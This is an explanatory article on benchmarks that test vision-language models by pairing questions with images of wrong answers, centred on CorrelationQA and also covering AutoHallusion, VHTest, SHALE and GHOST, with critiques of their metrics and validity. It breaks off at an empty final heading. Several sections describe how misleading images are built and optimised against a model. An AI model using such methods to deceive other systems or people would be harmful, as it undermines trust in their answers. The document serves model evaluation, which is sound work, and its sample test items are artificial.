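# Testing vision-language models with misleading images made from false answers

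## What the test is and what it is meant to measure

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text, such as a chatbot that accepts photographs. Papers also call it an MLLM or LVLM. One way to test such a model is to ask it a question with a known answer and attach a picture of a wrong answer.

*The Instinctive Bias* (Han, Lian and colleagues, 2024) includes a question from a benchmark called CorrelationQA in which the model has to name an African equine with black and white stripes, related to horses and donkeys. The correct answer is zebra, and the item also lists five wrong answers, including giraffe. The model gets the question together with a picture of a giraffe. It passes if it answers "zebra" and fails if it answers "giraffe".

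The giraffe picture is a spurious image, meaning that it shows a wrong answer to the question it accompanies. A picture of a zebra, the correct answer, would be a factual image. The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy with factual images minus its accuracy with spurious images, so a model that gets 80 questions in 100 right with factual images and 50 with spurious ones has a drop of 30 points. Because a factual image shows the correct answer, a large drop could mean either that the factual images helped the model or that the spurious ones hurt it. Distinguishing the two requires a text-only baseline, which is the model's accuracy on the same questions with no image.

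Han and colleagues also call their spurious images deceptive, and "fraudulent" would mean the same thing here, because the images mislead about the answer. They need not be forged, and a real photograph of a giraffe would work just as well. Detecting forged documents or AI-made pictures is a different task, which concerns where an image came from. A model could identify every AI-made picture and still call the striped equine a giraffe.

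### How the picture gets in, and where it comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that it converts into long lists of numbers. To give the model a picture, designers have to convert the picture into lists of the same length. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (Pathak and Han, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a vision encoder turns patches of the image into numerical features and a projector converts those features into the language model's format. The language model then receives the image and text tokens in one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

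According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Neighbouring patches are then averaged to produce 256 visual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL instead merges each two-by-two block of features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and the number of tokens varies with the image.

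The zebra question is perhaps 30 tokens long, so in Gemma 3 the giraffe image would make up around nine-tenths of the combined input. That share doesn't determine how much the image influences the answer. The input format doesn't mark the image as evidence or decoration, so the model has to infer which it is from its training and the wording of the question.

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion and many similar systems are diffusion models. In training, developers add noise to captioned images and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, usually in a compressed version of the image, and removes a little at a time while a numerical encoding of the prompt guides each step. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. Given the prompt "a photo of a giraffe", the model produces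 a picture of a giraffe, which is called a generated image to distinguish it from a photograph taken with a camera. A simpler way to show a vision-language model a wrong answer is to have software print the word "giraffe" on a white background. This is called a rendered-text image, though some papers call it a typography or OCR image.

### Whether "giraffe" is a hallucination

Researchers usually discuss these tests as part of the study of hallucination, which covers two kinds of error. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the input, which here is the image, while a factuality hallucination contradicts established facts about the world. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first with a description that turns apples into peaches and the second with a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. *Reliable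 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models without images.

The answer "giraffe" is hard to classify in this scheme. It agrees with the image, which shows a giraffe, but it is false because giraffes are not equines, so it looks like a factuality error. But Chen and colleagues attribute factuality errors to poor grounding in world knowledge, and a model that answers "zebra" without the picture has the knowledge it needs. Han and colleagues open with a similar example. LLaVA, an open model, correctly answered "Cairns" when it was given only the text of a question, but switched to the Eiffel Tower when a picture of the tower was added.

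Some papers extend faithfulness to the question as well as the source material. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts an answer as unfaithful if it strays from the constraints in the query. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts an answer as unfaithful if it misinterprets the question. By either definition, "giraffe" is faithful to the picture but unfaithful to the question. *HalluScore* also has a separate category of plain error, for incorrect output that does not assert an unsupported fact, and "giraffe" arguably belongs there. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap among such schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories, which seems right.

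Han and colleagues write of models hallucinating, but they also distinguish their subject from work on answers that contradict the image, and they prefer the terms "instinctive bias" and "visual illusion". The choice of term affects what one may conclude from a low score. A low score on items like the zebra is poor evidence that a model misdescribes pictures, because the model may have described the picture correctly when the question asked for something else.

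### Two tests that look alike

Another group of experiments uses very similar materials but scores answers the opposite way. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs so that, for example, a strawberry was blue. The right answer to a question about the strawberry's colour is then "blue", although nearly everything the model learned about strawberries in training points to red. Stored knowledge, which the papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and can recall without the image. A counterfactual image shows something contrary to common knowledge, and the correct answer is what the image shows.

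The zebra item rewards a model for setting aside an unhelpful picture, and the blue strawberry item rewards it for answering from the picture even when that contradicts its stored knowledge. A model that always followed the picture would get every item like the strawberry right and every item like the zebra wrong, while a model that ignored pictures would do the reverse if it had the facts. Neither model would be much use, but one of them would get full marks on a benchmark with only one kind of item.

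Both tests can use the same image. If the model sees the blue strawberry but is asked what colour strawberries usually are, the right answer becomes "red". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. The models scored between 86% and 96% when they had to report the colour shown, or when the strawberry was its normal red. When they had to give the usual colour but the image showed a recoloured object, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%.

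In that experiment, the wording makes clear which source the model should use, because "this" refers to the picture and "usually" refers to general knowledge. The zebra question is less clear. It refers to "this African equine" and ends by asking what it is, as someone might while pointing at the attached picture. Only the content of the description, the stripes and the word "equine", rules out the giraffe. A person sent the same message might wonder whether the sender had attached the wrong file, which is a fair objection to the design. But the description is still decisive, and "zebra" is the better answer.

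Studies disagree on whether models favour stored knowledge or the evidence in front of them. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) summarises several studies in which models kept to stored knowledge when the evidence contradicted it, which is the opposite of what Lietzow and colleagues found. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) examines a related disagreement over whether models favour text or images when the two conflict. It distinguishes between how strong the evidence from each source is and how heavily the model weights that source. A model can follow the text even though it gives images more weight, because the text is much clearer in that case. A similar distinction may explain part of the disagreement over stored knowledge, but the paper's account is about text and images.

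It helps to have a standard for what a model ought to do. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, borrow one from research on human perception, the ideal observer, which combines independent pieces of evidence by adding them up on a logarithmic scale. Applied to the zebra item, the rule would be:

log-odds of giraffe over zebra = log-odds before any evidence + shift from the picture + shift from the text

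By this standard, as Basavaraj and Chandel point out, a model is right to rely on a legible document rather than a picture too blurred to make out, but it should rely on a sharp picture when a document contradicts it. The giraffe picture is clear. How far it should shift the answer depends on how often the pictures people attach to questions show the answer. In ordinary use they often do, so some shift towards "giraffe" is reasonable. The text should easily outweigh the picture, though, because no giraffe fits the description.

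Basavaraj and Chandel used false documents paired with accurate photographs to measure how much weight four open models gave to the text and to the image. They report the weight of the text relative to the image, where 1 is balanced. Two LLaVA models gave the text too much weight, at 1.23 and 1.32, while InternVL3 gave it too little, at 0.68, and Qwen2-VL was close to balanced, at 0.94. Because the models differ in which source they favor, a result from one family is weak evidence about another.

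### What could make a score misleading

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure. A model that cannot recognise a giraffe will easily pass the zebra item, and its poor vision will be mistaken for good judgement. Han and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with their portraits of people, which did little to mislead models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

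Confounding occurs when something other than the property under test affects the score. Suppose a model tends to answer "giraffe" whatever the picture shows. Detecting this would also require a question about giraffes with a picture of a zebra. Basavaraj and Chandel built such reversed pairs to test conflicts between images and documents. Depending on the model, 27.9% to 40.6% of pairs received the same answer both times, although the contents of the image and document had been swapped. A test in only one direction could not have distinguished these cases from ones in which the model followed the document. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the components of a task separately. The text-only baseline tests knowledge, and checking that the model can name the animal in the picture would test vision.

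External validity is whether a result on test items holds for the cases met in use. (Bean and colleagues use the terms ecological and predictive validity, which mean much the same thing.) A model misled by a polished, generated image of a giraffe might do better or worse with a user's snapshot, so Han and colleagues repeated their test on two models with pictures from a search engine. Only 31.2% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' sample compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

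### Why the pictures are artificial

The main reason to use generated images instead of photographs, despite that worry, is scale. Somebody has to find and check a suitable photograph for every wrong answer, whereas a text-to-image model can draw thousands of wrong answers from a list. It can also draw things that existing collections lack. CHAIR, an early hallucination measure, covers only the 80 kinds of object annotated in COCO, a widely used photograph collection. According to Chen and colleagues, its successor OpenCHAIR used a language model to write captions about a much wider range of objects and a diffusion model to illustrate them.

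Another advantage of made images is control over what differs between them. Golovanevsky and colleagues chose objects on white backgrounds and changed only the hue inside the object's outline, leaving texture and shading alone, so a change in the answer must come from the colour or from some trace of the editing. MERLIM, another benchmark in Chen and colleagues' survey, compares a model's answers on a photograph and on a copy with one object removed and the hole filled in. Images generated from scratch give less control. The prompt fixes the subject, but a new prompt also changes the background, lighting and pose, so a generated zebra and a generated giraffe differ in much more than the animal.

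A group that wants to publish its test set also has to sort out the rights to any photographs it takes from the web. A generated picture has no photographer whose permission is needed, though the generator's licence terms still apply.

The last reason for generating new images is that existing ones may overlap with training data. By a count of Chen and colleagues' table, 14 of the 27 benchmarks for image-to-text models draw on COCO, and Basavaraj and Chandel point out that COCO's training photographs appear in the data used to tune LLaVA-style models. A model may do well on a picture because developers trained it on that picture. Chen and colleagues report that LLaVA and some other models hallucinated more on images from outside COCO than on images from it, and they suggest this overlap as a possible cause. A newly generated image cannot already be in a model's training data. This protection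 is partial, because text-to-image models learned from billions of web pictures and may produce an image close to a familiar one. The question may also be an old one even when the picture is new. The protection is also temporary, because once the benchmark is public, its images can end up in the next model's training data.

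## How a false answer becomes a test image

Han and colleagues built CorrelationQA almost entirely with software. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers, a text-to-image model drew the answers, and a short script printed them as words. The researchers supplied a few sample questions and a list of 13 categories: animal, art, city, colour, food, history, human, material, natural, objects, plant, sports and technology.

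### From a category to a set of pictures

Han and colleagues began their request to GPT-4 with three sample questions and answers. Each sample gave a roundabout description, followed by a short request for the name. Even for the animal category, none of the samples were about animals. One described the capital of Wales, and two described American authors with the first name Hillary. The request then called for 100 similar items about animals, each with a description as complex as possible, a correct answer and "other 5 wrong confusing answers". GPT-4 could fit only ten items into a reply, so they had it continue in batches of ten without repeating an answer.

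For the zebra, GPT-4 generated the wrong answers tiger, giraffe, leopard, hyena and elephant. Tigers have stripes and the other four live in Africa, as zebras do, but none is an equine. Other items mix close and distant alternatives. The wrong answers for the ostrich include the emu and the rhea, which look much like it, but also the penguin. How hard a wrong answer is to rule out depends only on how GPT-4 interprets the word "confusing".

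The researchers then put each of the six answers into the same prompt template for the text-to-image model. For the giraffe, the prompt is "A photo of giraffe, detailed, 8k, realistic, trending on artstation". ArtStation is a website where digital artists show their work, so the last phrase pulls the result towards polished illustration despite the word "photo". The "8k" is also a style cue and doesn't affect the image's size. The researchers generate each image at 1024 by 1024 pixels for detail, then shrink it to 512 by 512 for storage.

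The prompt contains the answer and nothing from the question. This hardly matters for a giraffe, which is recognizable in any setting, but it matters more for an answer with no fixed appearance, or with none at all, such as 5G. Han and colleagues mention a picture for *My Fair Lady* that a model might describe as a woman in a medieval-style hat with a flower on it. Nothing in such a picture identifies the musical, so it can do little to suggest a wrong answer.

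Printing the answer avoids this problem. The script uses Pillow, a Python image library, to write the word "giraffe" at font size 90 on a white square of 512 by 512 pixels. In a typical typeface, about ten letters fit across the square at that size, so a longer label such as "Los Angeles Lakers" would have to wrap or run off the edge. The idea of pairing generated images with images of printed text came from an earlier safety benchmark.

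For the third set of pictures, Han and colleagues typed the answers into a search engine and scaled the results to 512 pixels on one side (the longest side in one passage of the paper, the shorter in another). They report that the benchmark has 1,218 questions and 7,308 images, or six per question, but the question counts for the 13 categories add up to 1,308.

### What the model receives

Every input consists of the question, the instruction "Answer in no more than five words" and at most one image. The possible inputs for the zebra item are as follows.

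| Condition | What accompanies the zebra question |
|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | No image |
| Factual, generated | A generated zebra |
| Spurious, generated | A generated tiger, giraffe, leopard, hyena or elephant |
| Factual, rendered text | The word "zebra" on white |
| Spurious, rendered text | The word "tiger", "giraffe", "leopard", "hyena" or "elephant" on white |
| Search engine | A picture found under one of the same names |
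| Random | A picture from another category, such as food |

Han and colleagues tested nine models on the generated and rendered-text images. They compared the text-only and random conditions on four models and tried the search-engine pictures on two.

A reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer or a recognisable short form of it, such as "Lakers" for "Los Angeles Lakers". Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number of inputs.

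### What each choice controls

The factual image comes from the same generator and template as the spurious ones. If a model does worse with the giraffe than with the zebra, the style of the picture or the mere presence of a picture is therefore an unlikely cause. The random image makes it possible to separate the two parts of the accuracy drop, the help from the zebra and the harm from the giraffe:

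factual − spurious = (factual − random) + (random − spurious)

Each term is an accuracy. The first bracket measures how much a picture of the right answer helps compared with an irrelevant picture, and the second measures how much a picture of a wrong answer hurts by the same comparison. If a model scores 80% with factual images, 70% with random ones and 50% with spurious ones, 20 points of the 30-point drop from factual to spurious are harm. Comparing the random condition with the text-only baseline gives the effect of having any picture at all. A model that loses accuracy when shown an irrelevant picture, such as one of soup, is easily distracted, which is a different weakness from taking its answer from the picture.

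Using five wrong answers per question makes the result depend less on a single picture, since the generator might draw a poor hyena or the model might know a lot about leopards. But the five trials aren't independent. A model that doesn't know what a zebra is will probably fail all five, so 6,090 spurious trials (five for each of 1,218 questions) carry less information than 6,090 separate questions would. Accuracy with factual images rests on one generated picture per question, so a badly drawn zebra affects it more than a badly drawn hyena affects accuracy with spurious images.

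The word limit mainly makes replies easier to score. No correct answer in the benchmark is longer than five words, and software can search a short reply for the right name. The limit also discourages a model from listing several animals to be safe. But it leaves the model no room to work through the conflict in its reply, since "The picture shows a giraffe, but the description fits a zebra" is already eleven words. This fits poorly with the benchmark's stated purpose, because Han and colleagues contrast fast and slow thinking and want to test the slow kind. A model that reasons at length before it writes its reply is less affected by the limit, so its score isn't strictly comparable with those of the 2024 models. The matching rule can also accept a wrong answer, since "It is not a zebra" contains "zebra" and would pass.

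Han and colleagues call their generator Stable Diffusion, but the trained weights they used are those of playground-v2-1024px-aesthetic, a model that the company Playground says it trained from scratch. They preferred it to the more common Stable Diffusion XL because its pictures were more realistic and less often simple or counter-intuitive. Playground reports that in its own study of more than 2,600 prompts, people favoured the model's images 2.5 times as often as those from Stable Diffusion XL. The study asked about both beauty and fit to the prompt.

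A good image generator is important because a malformed giraffe may not suggest "giraffe", and the model being tested would then pass without having resisted a misleading cue. But how much people like a picture is only loosely related to whether the animal in it is recognisable, and giraffes in attractive generated images may be larger and clearer than those in users' photos.

The pipeline has no step to confirm that each picture shows its answer. Han and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4's answers by hand but describe no similar check of the images. Such checks can remove a lot of material. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) introduces ContraSense, a benchmark of counterintuitive pictures such as a green tiger. Its most common image problem was a picture that didn't fully match its caption, and only 4,698 items remained from 18,000 generated image-caption pairs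 after review by five experts. CorrelationQA would presumably have lost far fewer items, because a plain giraffe is much easier to draw than a green tiger and some of ContraSense's faults were in its questions, but the exact number is unknown.

The design also requires every answer to be an entity, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. This excludes questions about reasons or procedures.

### Editing a scene to contradict expectations

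Prompting an image generator with only the false answer gives every tested model the same picture of a giraffe, whether or not giraffes are likely to confuse that model. Later pipelines tailor the picture more closely to models' known or suspected weaknesses. They also put the right answer in the picture, as the blue strawberry items do, so their scores measure faithfulness to an image better than CorrelationQA's do.

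*AUTOHALLUSION* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) edits an image of a scene so that it contradicts what the tested model predicts the scene will contain. The process starts with the name of a scene, such as an office. The tested model lists what the scene might contain, and OpenAI's text-to-image model DALL-E 3 generates a picture of the scene. An object detector then checks which of the listed things appear in the picture. A photograph from the COCO dataset can replace the generated picture.

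The researchers then ask the tested model, using text alone, which objects would be out of place in the scene and which would almost certainly be there. They use its replies to make one of three edits. They may use software to paste in an object that doesn't belong, such as a cooking pot in an office. They may add one of two objects that usually appear together, such as a coffee maker, so that they can ask about the missing coffee beans. Or they may erase an object that the rest of the scene strongly suggests and have DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI model, fill the hole.

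Wu and colleagues express the aim as an optimisation problem over the image, the objects in question and the description of the scene:

maximise d(answer given the image, true answer)

subject to d(answer given the image, answer given only a description of the scene) ≤ ε

Here d measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, and ε is a small tolerance. The first line looks for wrong answers. The second keeps only those the model would also have given without seeing the picture, which is consistent with it having relied on its expectations. The description must not mention the object, because that would give the answer away. Solving this directly is hard, so the text-only questions are a shortcut for finding objects that the model rates as very likely or very unlikely.

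The final questions are about whether an object is present or where it is relative to another. Wu and colleagues ask each question several times with different amounts of context, then check whether any answer contradicts the known content of the edited picture or another answer. In one case, they pasted a running person into a street scene and asked about a smartphone. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, found no smartphone when asked directly. When the question first mentioned a person in the image, the model answered that the person seemed to be holding one. The contradiction shows that at least one answer was wrong, even if the editing software made a mistake, which is an advantage over scoring against a single label.

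The method reached a success rate of 97.7% on generated scenes, where a case succeeds if the model gives a wrong or inconsistent answer anywhere in a series of questions. The figure is therefore not the share of questions the model got wrong. When Wu and colleagues turned their checked cases into a fixed benchmark, GPT-4V-Turbo answered 66.0% of it correctly.

The edits themselves may cause some of the failures. The software cuts the object out of its background and stitches it into the scene, and Wu and colleagues concede that the result looks edited. In one example, GPT-4V's answer included the remark that a sheep on an office chair seemed to have been added digitally. The standard object is also small, at 200 by 200 pixels in a scene of 1024 by 1024, or about 4% of the area. The success rate against GPT-4V-Turbo was 98.0% with objects of 100 pixels a side and 89.5% with objects of 400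 pixels a side. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to small objects being harder to see, which isn't the weakness they set out to test, and they chose 200 pixels as a compromise.

Tailoring the picture to one model also complicates comparisons between models. Wu and colleagues found that a model usually hallucinated more when it had chosen the inserted object itself than when another model had chosen it. Tailored pictures are therefore useful for finding a particular model's weaknesses, but they are a poor way to rank models unless every model gets the same pictures.

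### Drawing from descriptions of known failures

*Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from mistakes that a model has already made. Its tool, VHTest, first searches COCO for pairs of photographs that are similar according to CLIP, the vision encoder in many vision-language models, but not according to another encoder, DINO v2. A pair qualifies if the cosine similarity of its two feature vectors, which can be at most 1, is at least 0.9 under CLIP and at most 0.55 under DINO v2. CLIP represents these visibly different pictures as nearly the same, so a language model that depends on CLIP may confuse them.

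Huang and colleagues took the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and wrote 800 questions about them, 100 for each of eight properties: existence, shape, colour, orientation, written characters, size, position and counting. GPT-4V got 204 wrong. They showed it examples of these mistakes, asked it to explain what in the picture had caused them, and had it condense ten explanations into one description for each property. The description for counting, for instance, includes objects that are closely packed, overlapping or only partly visible. DALL-E 3 then drew new pictures from each description. People wrote a question and answer for each picture, discarding any picture for which no question had a clear answer.

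The finished benchmark has 1,200 items and took about 300 hours of human work, or 15 minutes an item, which is a lot for a method that generates its pictures automatically. Because of this work, each question fits the picture that the generator actually drew, even when the picture departs from its prompt. In CorrelationQA, badly drawn pictures go directly into the test.

Images based on real mistakes appear to mislead models more. Huang and colleagues made ten counting items from mistakes by GPT-4V and ten from questions it had answered correctly, inventing a wrong answer for each of the latter. Three models averaged 20% accuracy on the first group and 50% on the second, though with ten items in each group, this is only suggestive. The image generator also made a difference. On 30 counting items from each generator, the same models averaged 14.4% with DALL-E 3 and 25.6% with Stable Diffusion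 XL, although GPT-4 had to write the prompts for Stable Diffusion XL because the descriptions alone gave poor images.

GPT-4V's accuracy was 74.5% on the original photographs and 38.3% on the generated pictures. Huang and colleagues conclude that photographs from existing collections are not enough to find hallucinations. The shape results complicate that conclusion. GPT-4V had made no mistakes about shape in the photographs, so all ten explanations behind that description came from invented mistakes, yet it answered only 48.7% of the new shape questions correctly. The photographs may have missed a real weakness, or crowded, strangely shaped drawings may be harder than photographs. Ambiguous pictures seem a less likely cause, because four people who labelled 100 items from a yes-or-no version of the benchmark agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.958, where 1 is complete agreement).

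Two members of the group later worked on reducing the human labour. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expands an existing item by negating its question and altering its image. A model gets credit only if it answers both the original and the negated question correctly, so one that always answers "yes" gets none.

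### Adding disturbances in layers

In *SHALE*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first generate an ordinary picture and then disturb it. They fill a template with entries from lists of objects, attributes and relations to get a prompt such as "A toy bear in brown in front of a television", from which Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws the picture. Software can derive from the prompt a question about the bear's colour and the answer, brown, without anyone looking at the picture.

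This only works if the picture matches the prompt, so Yan and colleagues check that it does. Two models score the match between image and text, and a person reviews the image if the average is below 0.85 or the scores differ too much. A text-recognition program checks the words in pictures that contain writing. In a sample of 500 images from the final set, fewer than 5% had small flaws such as distortions. The same filter might have caught the unidentifiable *My Fair Lady* picture in CorrelationQA.

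Yan and colleagues introduce disturbances at three levels. At the image level, they change the style, degrade the quality, add noise designed to confuse a vision encoder, or insert misleading words into the picture. At the instruction level, they replace the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with ones more similar to the correct answer, such as "squirrel" instead of "goose" when the answer is "raccoon". They may also put a false statement before the question, such as "There seems to be a squirrel in the forest". The third level combines image and instruction disturbances. For the zebra, this could be a picture of a zebra with the word "giraffe" printed on it and a question about which animal it shows, preceded by a statement that there seems to be a giraffe.

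Unlike a bare answer, this method lets researchers measure the effect of each disturbance separately. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, degraded images lowered the average score of 21 models only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.5%. Misleading words in the picture lowered it to 60.0%, and a false opening statement lowered it to 51.0%. With both, the average was 36.9%, slightly below the 38.1% that Yan and colleagues give for random guessing.

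Yan and colleagues also use a measure that would suit CorrelationQA. Their resistance rate is the share of a model's originally correct answers that stay correct after the disturbance. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right, then gets 20 of those wrong after the disturbance but gains 5 that it had missed. Its accuracy falls by 15 points, but its resistance rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, because the 5 gains don't offset the 20 losses. An equivalent test on CorrelationQA would take only the questions a model answers correctly without an image and count how many it gets wrong when a misleading image is added, such as the giraffe in the zebra item.

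Templates allow this control, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting pictures may not capture the complexity of real scenes and that their benchmark is therefore limited to fairly basic settings.

### Letting the model's reaction shape the picture

None of these pipelines changes a picture in response to how the tested model reacts to it. Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, do. They start with a photograph that lacks some object, say a banana on a plate with no knife, and adjust the photograph's CLIP features step by step to minimise a sum of three terms:

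−log p("yes") + λ₁ × similarity to "knife" + λ₂ × distance from the original

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident that a knife is present. The second penalizes adding an actual knife, and the third keeps the picture close to the original. The λ values set the relative weights of the terms. A diffusion model then turns the adjusted features into a picture, starting from a partly noised version of the photograph. The method discards the picture if an object detector finds a knife in it.

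Yazdan Parast and colleagues obtained 2,816 misleading pictures from 9,423 photographs for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Pictures made for that model also misled OpenAI's GPT-4o 66.5% of the time, so the weaknesses aren't unique to one system. The researchers count AutoHallusion among the methods that lack feedback from the tested model, which is a little unfair, since AutoHallusion uses that model to help choose which object to insert.

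Optimising an image against a model makes it harder to be sure the model is wrong. In the banana example, the method reshaped the stem until it resembled the edge of a knife. People judged the target object absent in 89% of their responses to such pictures, but not in the other 11%.

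## Experiments that show models a picture of a wrong answer

The main results for this design are Han and colleagues' CorrelationQA scores for nine vision-language models. All nine models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date.

### The CorrelationQA scores

In symbols, accuracy is C/T, for C correct answers out of T inputs, and the accuracy drop is A_f − A_s, where f stands for factual images and s for spurious ones. Han and colleagues also divide the drop by A_f, to allow for models that start from different levels:

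declined ratio = (A_f − A_s) / A_f

A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.45 to 0.15 are both drops of 0.30, but the declined ratio is 33% for the first and 67% for the second.

The table shows the average scores for both kinds of image. Han and colleagues publish A_s and the drop, and adding them gives A_f.

| Model | A_f, generated | A_s, generated | Drop, generated | A_f, rendered text | A_s, rendered text | Drop, rendered text |
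|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Idefics | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
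| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4V | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Eight of the nine models had a larger drop with rendered text than with generated images. The average drop was 0.19 with generated images and 0.46 with rendered text, and Qwen-VL's rose from 0.29 to 0.75. GPT-4V's drop shrank from 0.32 to 0.27. Its accuracy with spurious images was 0.57 both times, so the difference comes from the factual images, where it did slightly worse when the right answer was printed than when it was drawn. Han and colleagues don't explain this odd result. GPT-4V's average accuracy with spurious images stayed the same, but its accuracy in individual categories changed in opposite directions. With wrong animals, it scored 0.51 when they were pictured and 0.70 when their names were printed. With wrong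 technologies, it fell from 0.76 with pictures to 0.36 with printed names.

GPT-4V had the largest absolute drop in factual accuracy with generated images, but MiniGPT-4 had a higher declined ratio. It lost 49% of its factual accuracy, while GPT-4V lost 36%.

CogVLM's average drops in accuracy are misleadingly small. With generated images, it scored zero in history, objects and technology whether the picture showed the right answer or a wrong one. This looks more like a fault in the run than a lack of knowledge, since the model did reasonably well in other categories. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so each of these categories counted as a drop of zero in the average. Leaving them out raises CogVLM's average drop with generated images from 0.19 to about 0.26. With rendered text, where it also scored zero on people, the average drop rises from 0.46 to about 0.63.

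The drop depended heavily on the subject of the question. With generated images, it was largest for plants (0.38), animals (0.37) and colours (0.33) and smallest for history (0.03), technology (0.05) and art (0.06). Han and colleagues explain this by how easily a picture can show the answer, which is hard for something like the Industrial Revolution. The rendered-text results support this, because a printed label conveys "Industrial Revolution" as well as it conveys "giraffe", and with printed labels the drop rose to 0.22 for history, 0.36 for art and, from 0.07, to 0.44 for people. The drops with rendered text still ranged from 0.22 for history to 0.57 for materials, the same spread of 0.35 as with generated images, so Han and colleagues aren't quite right that the categories no longer differ much once the answers are printed.

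Han and colleagues suggest that printed words mislead models more overall because the image contains nothing but the wrong answer. A generated picture of a giraffe also includes grass and sky, while the printed version is a single word on a white square, and these models could read well enough to understand the word.

Han and colleagues attribute the small drops of the two LLaVA models to training data. LLaVA's developers trained it partly on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, two sets of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, while most of the other models learned from pairs in which the image contained the answer. This explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not retrain a model to check it. They also conclude that the bias is unrelated to model size, but their only comparison within a single family is between LLaVA's two sizes.

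### Separating help from harm

The text-only baseline, written A_0, can take the place of the random image in splitting the drop into help and harm:

A_f − A_s = (A_f − A_0) + (A_0 − A_s)

The first bracket is the help and the second is the harm. Two invented models show how much the drop can conceal.

| | A_f | A_0 | A_s | Drop | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
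| Model Q | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Model P answers 60% of the questions correctly without a picture, 90% with a picture of the right answer, and 50% with a picture of a wrong one. Model Q answers 85% correctly without a picture, but wrong pictures lower its accuracy by 37 points, compared with 10 for P. CorrelationQA is meant to detect models that are misled by wrong pictures, as Q is, but both models have the same 40-point drop from right pictures to wrong ones. The declined ratio doesn't distinguish them either, at 44% for P and 45% for Q.

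When rendered text replaced generated images, average accuracy fell by 0.13 with spurious images (from 0.45 to 0.32) and rose by 0.14 with factual ones (from 0.64 to 0.78). So about half of the extra drop from factual to spurious images arose because a printed right answer helps a model more than a drawn one. A model that repeated any word in the image would score 1 with factual images and 0 with spurious ones. Qwen-VL came close to this, scoring 0.90 and 0.15.

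LLaVA-1.5-7B looks less impressive by the same reasoning. When the image showed the right answer, it scored only 0.66, while Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 all reached at least 0.90. It seems to have made little use of the image, whether the image was right or wrong. That helps on questions like the zebra one but hurts when a user attaches a picture because it contains the answer.

Han and colleagues did measure A_0, but only for four models, and they report the average. Accuracy was about the same without an image as with a factual generated image. It was much lower in every other condition, which implies that a random picture from another category also reduced accuracy. Spurious images reduced it the most, especially images of printed words. If factual images barely helped, nearly all of the drop with generated images was harm done by the spurious ones, and CorrelationQA measured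 roughly what it was supposed to.

That conclusion depends on the baseline, though. An average over four models can hide the difference between a model like P and one like Q. The comparison also leaves out factual rendered text, which probably helped most. Han and colleagues infer from the comparison that images don't improve answers even when they show the answer, but the table's averages suggest that printed answers did help.

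Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 20% of the questions without an image, because of a limit on how many requests they could send. GPT-4 got almost all of them right. If "almost all" means 97%, comparing that with GPT-4V's scores with generated images gives help of 0.89 − 0.97 = −0.08 and harm of 0.97 − 0.57 = 0.40, so the published drop of 0.32 would understate the damage. But GPT-4 also wrote the questions and the answer key, so its high score partly reflects agreement with its own answers, and the true A_0 for GPT-4V may be lower.

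### What an irrelevant picture costs

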